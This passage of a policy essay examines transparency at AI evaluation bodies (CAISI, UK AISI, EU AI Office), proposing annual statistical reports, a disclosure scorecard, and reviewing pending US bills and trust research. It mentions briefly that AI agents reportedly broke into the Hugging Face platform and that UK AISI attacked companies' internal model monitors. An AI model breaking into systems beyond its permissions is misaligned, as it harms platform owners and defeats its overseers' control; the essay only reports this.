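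A report on an American model may draw on confidential help from its developer, and publishing it may tell foreign spies which model is most worth stealing. These are reasonable concerns, but neither would justify withholding everything about a model that has been on sale for months. UK AISI has published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, in July, early lessons from attacking the systems that leading AI companies use internally to monitor their models.

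The stated reason for the pause may also have expired. The pause was supposed to last while the government carried out EO 14409, and officials finished the framework in August. They could argue that they are still carrying out the order, since companies continue to submit models. A dated public notice would have settled this: "From 9 June we will not publish reports on unreleased American models. The National Cyber Director requested this. We will review the decision on 1 September."

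### What an annual report should count

Outsiders can't easily measure a pause in publication because they can't count unreleased reports. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it has published fewer than ten reports on named models. Many of the other evaluations may have been repeat tests, or tests of models that companies never released. An annual report of how many evaluations were finished and how many were published would at least show how the published share changes from year to year.

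UK AISI already publishes a yearly review, and the one for 2025 is a numbered list of achievements. A statistical report would instead cover the same measures every year, including those that make the body look bad.

The US intelligence agencies have published such a report since 2014, the year after the Snowden leaks, and Congress made much of it compulsory in 2015. It shows that secret organisations can publish figures without exposing individual operations. For example, readers could see that the number of targets in one surveillance programme aimed at foreigners abroad had tripled, from 89,138 in 2013 to 268,590 in 2023, without learning any target's name.

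The same report shows why a body must define what it counts. For 2022, it lists 204,090 FBI searches for Americans' information in that programme's data under the old counting method, and 119,383 under a new one that removed duplicates. The 2021 total was about 3.4 million under the old method, and more than half of those searches came from one investigation into attempted cyberattacks. Without that explanation, a reader might have concluded that the FBI had nearly stopped making these searches.

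An evaluation body would face the same difficulty. If it tests 14 models, each for cyber, biological and chemical risks, it could report either 14 evaluations or 42. Counting models is clearer, with a separate figure for each risk.

The intelligence report does not estimate how many Americans' messages the programme collects. The government has never published such an estimate, although members of Congress have asked for one for years. An annual report can therefore contain many accurate figures and still leave out the most important one. An evaluation body is probably most likely to omit the number of real users' conversations it holds.

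The table shows an invented annual report for a body that has agreements with five developers.

| Line | Entry for the year |
| --- | --- |
| Models evaluated | Before release: 10–14. After release: 21 |
| Reports | Published: 9. Stopped by a developer: 1. Stopped by officials: 2 |
| Agreements | In force: 5, one of them renegotiated in May |
| Participants' records | Held on 1 January: 5,000. Collected: 2,000. Deleted: 4,200. Held on 31 December: 2,800 |
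| Users' conversations | None held or received |
| Transfers | Test transcripts to three agencies, including one intelligence agency. No participants' records |
| Breaches and incidents | Personal data breaches: 1, affecting 40 people. Other incidents: 2 |
| Transcripts due for deletion | 18,000, of which 17,400 deleted on time and 600 late |
| Complaints | Received: 6. Upheld: 2 |
| Conflicts of interest | Staff who stood aside from a test: 4. Staff who left for a developer: 3 |

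In the line on participants' records, each report's closing total should be the next report's opening total. Here, the opening 5,000 plus 2,000 new records minus 4,200 deletions leaves 2,800. If the next report started from 3,100, readers would know that the body had miscounted, recovered deleted files or changed its definition. They could ask which without seeing any records. Auditors could compare the totals with the database.

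The deletion line gives the number of transcripts due for deletion as well as the number deleted. Reporting only that 17,400 were deleted would leave out the 600 late deletions, or 3.3% of those due. The report should explain any large number of late deletions. One good reason would be that the transcripts were still needed for an investigation.

Breaches and other incidents belong on the same line but need separate counts. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that a July 2026 incident led UK AISI to change its evaluation protocols. A count of stolen or lost personal data might have missed that incident. The entry should link to the incident report and list which of the promised changes the body has made.

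Disclosures about data transfers need the most detail about who receives the data. "Shared with government partners" could refer to a laboratory that studies viruses or an agency that hacks foreign computers. If an agency's name is classified, the body can still publish what type of agency it is, as in the table.

Conflicts of interest are common because few people can test advanced models and the developers employ many of them. CEPA mentions someone who helped set up the UK institute and is now founding an AI start-up in San Francisco. That isn't improper, and a ban on hiring from industry would leave an evaluation body with fewer people who understand the models. But the body should publish how many of its staff tested a former employer's model, how many left to join a company whose model they had tested, and how many own shares in a developer.

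The body should send overseers a fuller version of its public report, with names and exact figures, on the day of publication so that they can object quickly if the public version is misleading.

### Why some counts need bands

With only five developers, publishing the exact number of models tested can reveal one developer's confidential test. Suppose the body reports that it tested 12 models before release, and four developers have publicly acknowledged all of their tests, 11 in total. The remaining test must be of the fifth developer's model. If that company has announced nothing, its rivals now know that it has a new model nearly ready.

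If the body publishes "10–14" instead, rivals can no longer tell whether the fifth developer has a new model. The developer could have had anywhere from zero to three tests, because the total cannot be lower than the 11 already known.

Bands do not always hide which companies had models tested. If the four companies had acknowledged only nine tests, the same band would show that the fifth had at least one. Officials should therefore subtract the tests already made public from both ends of the band before they publish it. They should also be careful with running totals. If a total goes from 41 to 42 in a month when only one developer was preparing a release, readers can guess whose model the body tested.

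An evaluation body should publish exact numbers of breaches, complaints and late deletions, because wide ranges hide too much and these numbers reveal little about developers' product plans. US law lets companies report the national security orders they receive in ranges such as 0–499, so a reader can't tell whether a company received one order or 400. If an evaluation body reported "0–4 breaches", readers couldn't tell whether there had been any, which is the most important fact.

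Publishing the exact number late is often better than publishing only a band. A year later, most of the tested models will be on sale, and the body can replace "10–14" with "12". It could also ask the fifth developer whether it objects to the exact number. The developer may not object, since companies often announce government tests themselves.

### Bills that would give CAISI a basis in law

No statute requires CAISI to exist or to publish such a report. The Commerce Secretary was able to remake the institute in 2025 because his department had set it up, and a future secretary could close it. A statute could protect the centre from such changes and specify what it must report to Congress.

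A bipartisan Senate bill in 2024 would have established the AI Safety Institute by law, but Congress did not pass it. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), dated 26 February, reuses the earlier bill's title.

The main effort in the House began with a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is dated 2 June, the day the president signed EO 14409. Its first title covers the governance of advanced AI.

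In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that grew out of this plan. It would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy advanced AI. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill a national, risk-based framework.

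Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill with the same six sponsors that would write CAISI into law and have it certify "independent verification organizations". Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. Developers would have to give the auditors sufficient access to company materials, and the auditors would send their reports to CAISI.

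As a result, CAISI would know much more about companies, but the public might not see much of that information. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act once the government has them. Developers could keep sensitive parts confidential while giving the regulator full copies. Because the exemption would be in a statute, officials could probably withhold a report without showing that releasing it would cause harm.

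The sponsors have a fair reason for the exemption. An auditor who expects competitors to read a report may leave out the most useful details, and a company may resist giving access. But a blanket exemption would also cover harmless information, such as the date of an audit or the number of problems the company fixed. Congress could keep the exemption and require CAISI to publish yearly totals of audits received, serious problems found and problems still open after six months, given as ranges where necessary.

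LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on 23 July, and lists no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one sponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, he also wanted to add language on containing models. By mid-September, some House Democrats were asking the speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

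Any bill that Congress has not passed will lapse when its current term ends on 3 January 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, which would give them a chance to add reporting duties. UK AISI has no statute of its own either. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation to make it independent of his department, but in 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office instead.

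## Checking whether the disclosures are good enough

A journalist or parliamentary researcher can judge an evaluation body by scoring its public documents out of 30 against the 15 items below. An item scores 0 if there seems to be nothing public about it, 1 for a general statement, and 2 for a statement specific enough that someone could prove it wrong.

The scores are judgments made for this reference, and none of the three bodies has had a chance to correct them. Only statements about evaluations count, so UK AISI gets no credit for its precise rules on job applicants' records. Laws written for this kind of work, such as the EU AI Act, also count, but general privacy and freedom of information laws don't, because they cover nearly every public body. The table also leaves out the EO 14409 framework, which other agencies run.

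| Item | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. List of the data it holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Data it collects from people in experiments | 0 | 2: papers give numbers and questions | 0 |
| 3. Whether it holds real users' conversations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Purpose and legal basis for using personal data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Who may see the data | 0 | 1: software for auditing calls to models | 1: confidentiality duties |
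| 6. When it deletes data | 0 | 0 | 1: when officials no longer need it |
| 7. Who receives copies | 1: names a taskforce of agencies | 1: policy on participants' transcripts | 1: foreign regulators that keep secrets |
| 8. What has gone wrong | 0 | 2: incident report with figures | 0 |
| 9. Which developers give access, and since when | 2: five companies, with dates | 2: two memoranda in full | 2: developers under the Act, since August 2026 |
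| 10. Conditions of access to models | 1: "frequently" with reduced safeguards | 1: "priority" access | 2: set out in Article 92 |
| 11. Developers' rights over reports | 0 | 0 | 1: protection of trade secrets |
| 12. What it withholds, and why | 0 | 1: reasons given for one study | 1: types of protected information |
| 13. Who oversees it, and what they found | 0 | 1: names one study's ethics reviewers | 1: must consult the AI Board |
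| 14. Figures on its work | 1: more than 40 evaluations | 1: yearly list of achievements | 0 |
| 15. Staff conflicts of interest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 30 | 5 | 12 | 10 |

CAISI scores 5 (one 2 and three 1s), or 17% of the maximum. UK AISI scores 12 (three 2s and six 1s), or 40%. The EU AI Office scores 10 (two 2s and six 1s), or 33%.

All three bodies score 0 on four items: the list of data they hold, users' conversations, the legal basis and conflicts of interest. CAISI could raise its total from 5 to 11 by publishing just three sentences, stating whether it holds users' conversations, when it deletes transcripts and whether a developer can block a report.

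UK AISI's lead over CAISI is fairly solid, since a scorer would have to change seven points to erase it, but its lead over the EU AI Office isn't. All ten of the office's points come from the AI Act, so a scorer who counted only what the office had written would give it 0. But the table assumes that the European Commission's public register of data processing has no entry for the office's evaluations. A detailed entry could add five points, for the kinds of data, the purpose, the recipients and the deletion deadline, which would put the office ahead with 15.

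### What a score can hide

Researchers who score AI companies have run into similar problems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of an index that rates developers on 100 indicators. The team writes the indicators, selects companies, gathers information, scores it, and contacts the companies to clarify their practices. In 2025 the team scored 13 companies, giving IBM 95 out of 100 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each.

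Changing the indicators makes scores harder to compare over time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but the team had also rewritten many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Part of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The averages don't show how much of the rest comes from harder indicators. Anyone who revises a scorecard for evaluation bodies should score one year under both the old and new indicators, so that readers can distinguish changes in disclosure from changes in the scorecard.

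An item can also be unfair to a body that has nothing to disclose. UK AISI earns two points for describing the people in its experiments. If the EU AI Office runs no such experiments, that item shouldn't count against it, and its score should be 10 out of 28, or 36%. The office could resolve this by stating that it runs none.

Adding up the items also means choosing weights, even if the scorer never mentions them. The company index gives the water used in training a model the same weight as the names of outsiders who assessed its risks. In the table above, doubling the weight of the three items on developers (9 to 11) would add three points to UK AISI's total and five to the EU AI Office's, tying them at 15 out of 36. Someone who cares only about privacy might count just the first eight items, which would give UK AISI 6 points out of 16, the EU AI Office 3 and CAISI 1. Publishing the whole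 table is therefore better than publishing a ranking.

Scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher. In 2024, the team asked every company for a report, and companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures benefit the public, but a low score may mean only that a company didn't prepare a report. Anyone scoring evaluation bodies should send each one a draft and allow a few weeks for it to point out documents the scorer missed.

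The most serious weakness is that a body can publish a rule and break it. For example, one indicator in the company index covers whether a developer has disclosed a policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI had disclosed enough to satisfy it and Anthropic had not, although Anthropic did at least as well on nearly every other indicator. OpenAI's better result on this indicator doesn't show that it deletes data any sooner than Anthropic does.

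*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "trust but verify" approach to AI companies, combining published information with independent checks of safety claims. The same approach would suit the bodies that test those companies. A scorer could add a second column that gives one point for each item an independent inspector has confirmed. For now, CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office would probably all get 0 out of 15 in that column, for lack of any public audit.

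### Does disclosure raise trust?

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports a 2025 survey across OECD member countries in which only 32% of people were confident that government agencies using AI would protect personal information, and 34% that they would be transparent about it. People who were confident in how public bodies handle data tended to be more optimistic about government AI. But this doesn't show that better disclosure would make people more optimistic, because those who already trust the government may give more favorable answers to every question.

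Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people read. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of transparency on trust in government*, ran three experiments with 381 Dutch students and three with 279 South Korean students. Some students read government web pages about a decision, a policy or its results, and a control group read nothing. The students then rated the government organisation's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

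Among Korean participants, complete information about how officials reached a decision lowered ratings of competence by 0.93 points. Balanced information on a policy's good and bad sides lowered them by 0.4. Neither had a significant effect in the Netherlands.

The researchers attribute the difference to national culture, but the Dutch students read about local air pollution and the Koreans about national policy on identity theft. They chose topics that people in each country cared about, which is reasonable, but the topic or the level of government could explain the result just as well. The largest effect also seems to rest on fewer than 60 students. The researchers also call one Dutch result significant at p = 0.158, although their threshold was 0.05.

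Later research is slightly more encouraging. In *25 Years of Transparency Research*, Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017) reviewed 187 studies, 15 of which used data to test how transparency affects trust. Seven found a positive effect, three a negative one, four a mixture and one no effect. Results were more favourable in surveys than in experiments, which would be expected if people who trust their government also see it as open. A meta-analysis of 436 estimates from 49 studies found a small positive average effect of 0.13.

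The 2017 review found much stronger support for benefits other than trust. All seven studies of corruption found less of it where government was more transparent. An evaluation body could therefore have good reasons to publish its rules even if doing so didn't increase trust.

The closest parallels to an evaluation body are three Dutch regulators that supervise schools, health care and financial markets. For *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 adults in a sample designed to match the Dutch population. The control group read only a general description of a regulator. The others also read how the regulator gave an organisation that had broken the rules a second chance and later punished it. Some of them got an explanation of the procedure, the reasons, or both.

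Information about the decisions raised trust overall, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in people's answers (a partial eta squared of 0.020). The effect was clear for the education and health inspectorates but not statistically significant for the financial regulator. Giving reasons worked better than other kinds of information only for the education inspectorate.

An AI evaluation body probably has more in common with the financial regulator than with the other two, because its work is technical and few people have dealt with it. Only 28% of participants said they had a reasonable idea of what the financial regulator did, compared with 59% for the education inspectorate. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggest that information may do less to make an abstract field feel close to people's lives, though they didn't test this explanation.

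Telling people about their right to information seems to do even less. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin) reports two experiments in which awareness of US freedom of information rights had no relation to trust in agencies, or a slightly negative one. So a body that mainly advertises how to file a request shouldn't expect to gain much trust.

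In an online experiment with 570 people, Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2014), in *The Effects of Transparency on the Perceived Trustworthiness of a Government Organization*, found that transparency's effect on perceived trustworthiness also depended on what participants already knew and how readily they trusted government. The summary *Transparency and Trust in Government* explains that people who know a topic well tend to judge new information against what they know. Privacy advocates know a lot about government data and often start out distrustful, so results from students or the general public may not apply to them.

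### Experiments on government AI

Newer studies ask people about AI that governments use, which still differs from AI that governments test. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, presented people with a refused visa application and a suspicion of welfare fraud, both involving an algorithm. Explaining the algorithm's decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection. Some of the effect extended to trust in the human official. The results differed between the two scenarios.

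Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025) repeated the study in China for *A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”*. They confirmed the benefit of explanations but found that access to the algorithm also mattered. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports that explanations increased trust in two representative experiments, the first with 717 people, on a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. In the UK, Horvath, James and colleagues (2025), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked people to judge AI systems for processing permits, such as visas, while varying the systems' features. Acceptance was higher when a system was transparent, and also when the data was not shared. The second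 finding suggests that people respond to the content of a data rule, so an evaluation body that disclosed wide sharing could lose support.

Privacy concerns seem particularly hard to reduce. In *Explaining Algorithms*, Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026) tested plain explanations of six AI and algorithmic systems on representative samples in France, Germany and Italy. The explanations made people modestly more willing to leave decisions to the systems, but privacy concerns persisted. In a 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), general information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for government projects. People's existing privacy concerns and trust in government predicted their answers better than the information did.

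The Belgian study used general promises, while the more successful experiments used explanations of a particular decision, such as why a regulator had fined a school. If this difference matters, an evaluation body would gain more from explaining why it kept one set of transcripts for an extra year than from publishing a page of principles. No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches for a body that tests AI.

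These studies have another limitation as evidence that missing disclosures make privacy advocates distrust evaluation bodies. In most of the experiments, the comparison group had less information, but nobody told them that officials had refused to release it. A refusal like the one over the EO 14409 framework may affect trust much more than a missing web page that most people would never have looked for.

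### Trust in bodies that deserve it

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the aim of raising trust. The more someone trusts a dishonest adviser, the worse off they end up. O'Neill argued that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and refuse to trust those who don't. To do this, they need evidence they can check about whether a person or institution is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

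In O'Neill's view, publishing more doesn't necessarily provide that evidence. Too many documents can leave readers more confused, and officials who expect their writing to be published may write evasively. O'Neill regarded deception as a greater threat to trust than secrecy. An institution should therefore start by deserving trust, and then make it easy for people to find out if it fails to.

This could explain why the average effects are so small. Suppose ten bodies each start with a trust rating of 50 out of 100, and five handle data well while the other five handle it badly. All ten publish full records. Trust in the good bodies rises to 70, and trust in the bad ones falls to 30. The average is still 50, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would report that disclosure had no effect, even though trust now better reflects how each body handles data.

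In the 2013 study, Dutch students who read about poor results rated the government organisation as less competent than students who read about good results did, which is how people should respond to evidence. The fall in the Korean ratings might also have been justified, since the country had recorded more than a million cases of identity theft in a decade. But the researchers didn't measure how competent the Korean government was, so we can't tell whether the students had become too harsh or had been too generous before.

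O'Neill's argument can accommodate almost any result, because a rise in trust can be taken to show that the body deserved it and a fall that it didn't. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to know in advance which bodies were sound. They could write records for two invented evaluation bodies, one of which misses its deletion dates and lets former contractors keep their logins. Half of the participants would read the records and half would read only general descriptions. If O'Neill is right, those who read the records should trust the sound body more than the other one, and by a wider margin than those who read the descriptions. None of the experiments described above was set up this way.

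*Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that people felt they understood an algorithm if they believed an explanation of it was available, even if they never read the explanation. This could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. An evaluation body might likewise gain undeserved trust from a "Transparency" link on its home page. O'Neill's argument therefore supports the emphasis on checkable statements, but it depends on somebody checking them. For deletion logs or access records, that will usually be an auditor or a specialist.

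### Signs of disclosure for show

Two recent studies of government AI disclosures show what can go wrong when agencies publish mainly because they have to. In *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the statements that Australian agencies must publish about their use of AI, and found them for 101 of 173 agencies. The typical statement was about 500 words long and was written at a college reading level.

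Every statement mentioned compliance with rules, in about eight passages on average, but only 41% defined what the agency meant by AI. An outsider can check an evaluation body's documents for the same imbalance by counting the sentences that cite a duty and those that describe something the body did. The EU AI Office's score has this weakness, since all its points come from legal duties and none from describing an actual evaluation. That may change as the office uses its new powers.

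*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 409 entries in the Canadian federal government's first AI register. It found that the entries described the tools but contained little about the training, judgment and uncertainty involved in using them. It warns that such registers could become "a performative compliance exercise". The equivalent at an evaluation body would be a protocol that names the encryption software but not who can approve exceptions to the access rules.

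An undated policy is another warning sign, because readers can't tell which rules applied when something went wrong. But a date alone isn't enough, since 98% of the Australian statements included information about updates. A better test is whether the text changed after an event that should have changed it. UK AISI's privacy notice failed this test after the move to the Cabinet Office, though that looks more like a slow update than deception.

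A disclosure should also identify who is responsible for carrying out each rule. "Transcripts will be deleted after three years" doesn't identify who has to delete them. A checker can write to the body and ask which official is responsible and when that person last carried out the rule. A body that wants to protect junior staff from hostile intelligence services can give a job title instead of a name.

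A body that reports no failures for several years deserves suspicion. If bodies of a certain size average one reportable incident a year, and incidents happen independently, the chance of a year without any is about 37%, so one clean report means little. The chance of five consecutive clean years is only about 0.7%. A body with such a record may be unusually careful, but it may also have defined "incident" very narrowly or stopped looking. Outsiders should ask how it searches for incidents and how many near misses it found.

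UK AISI's 2026 incident report is a good sign by this standard. It lets outsiders ask for the results of the institute's audit of past evaluations and check whether the promised changes appear in later tests. But one candid report doesn't show that the institute discloses every failure.
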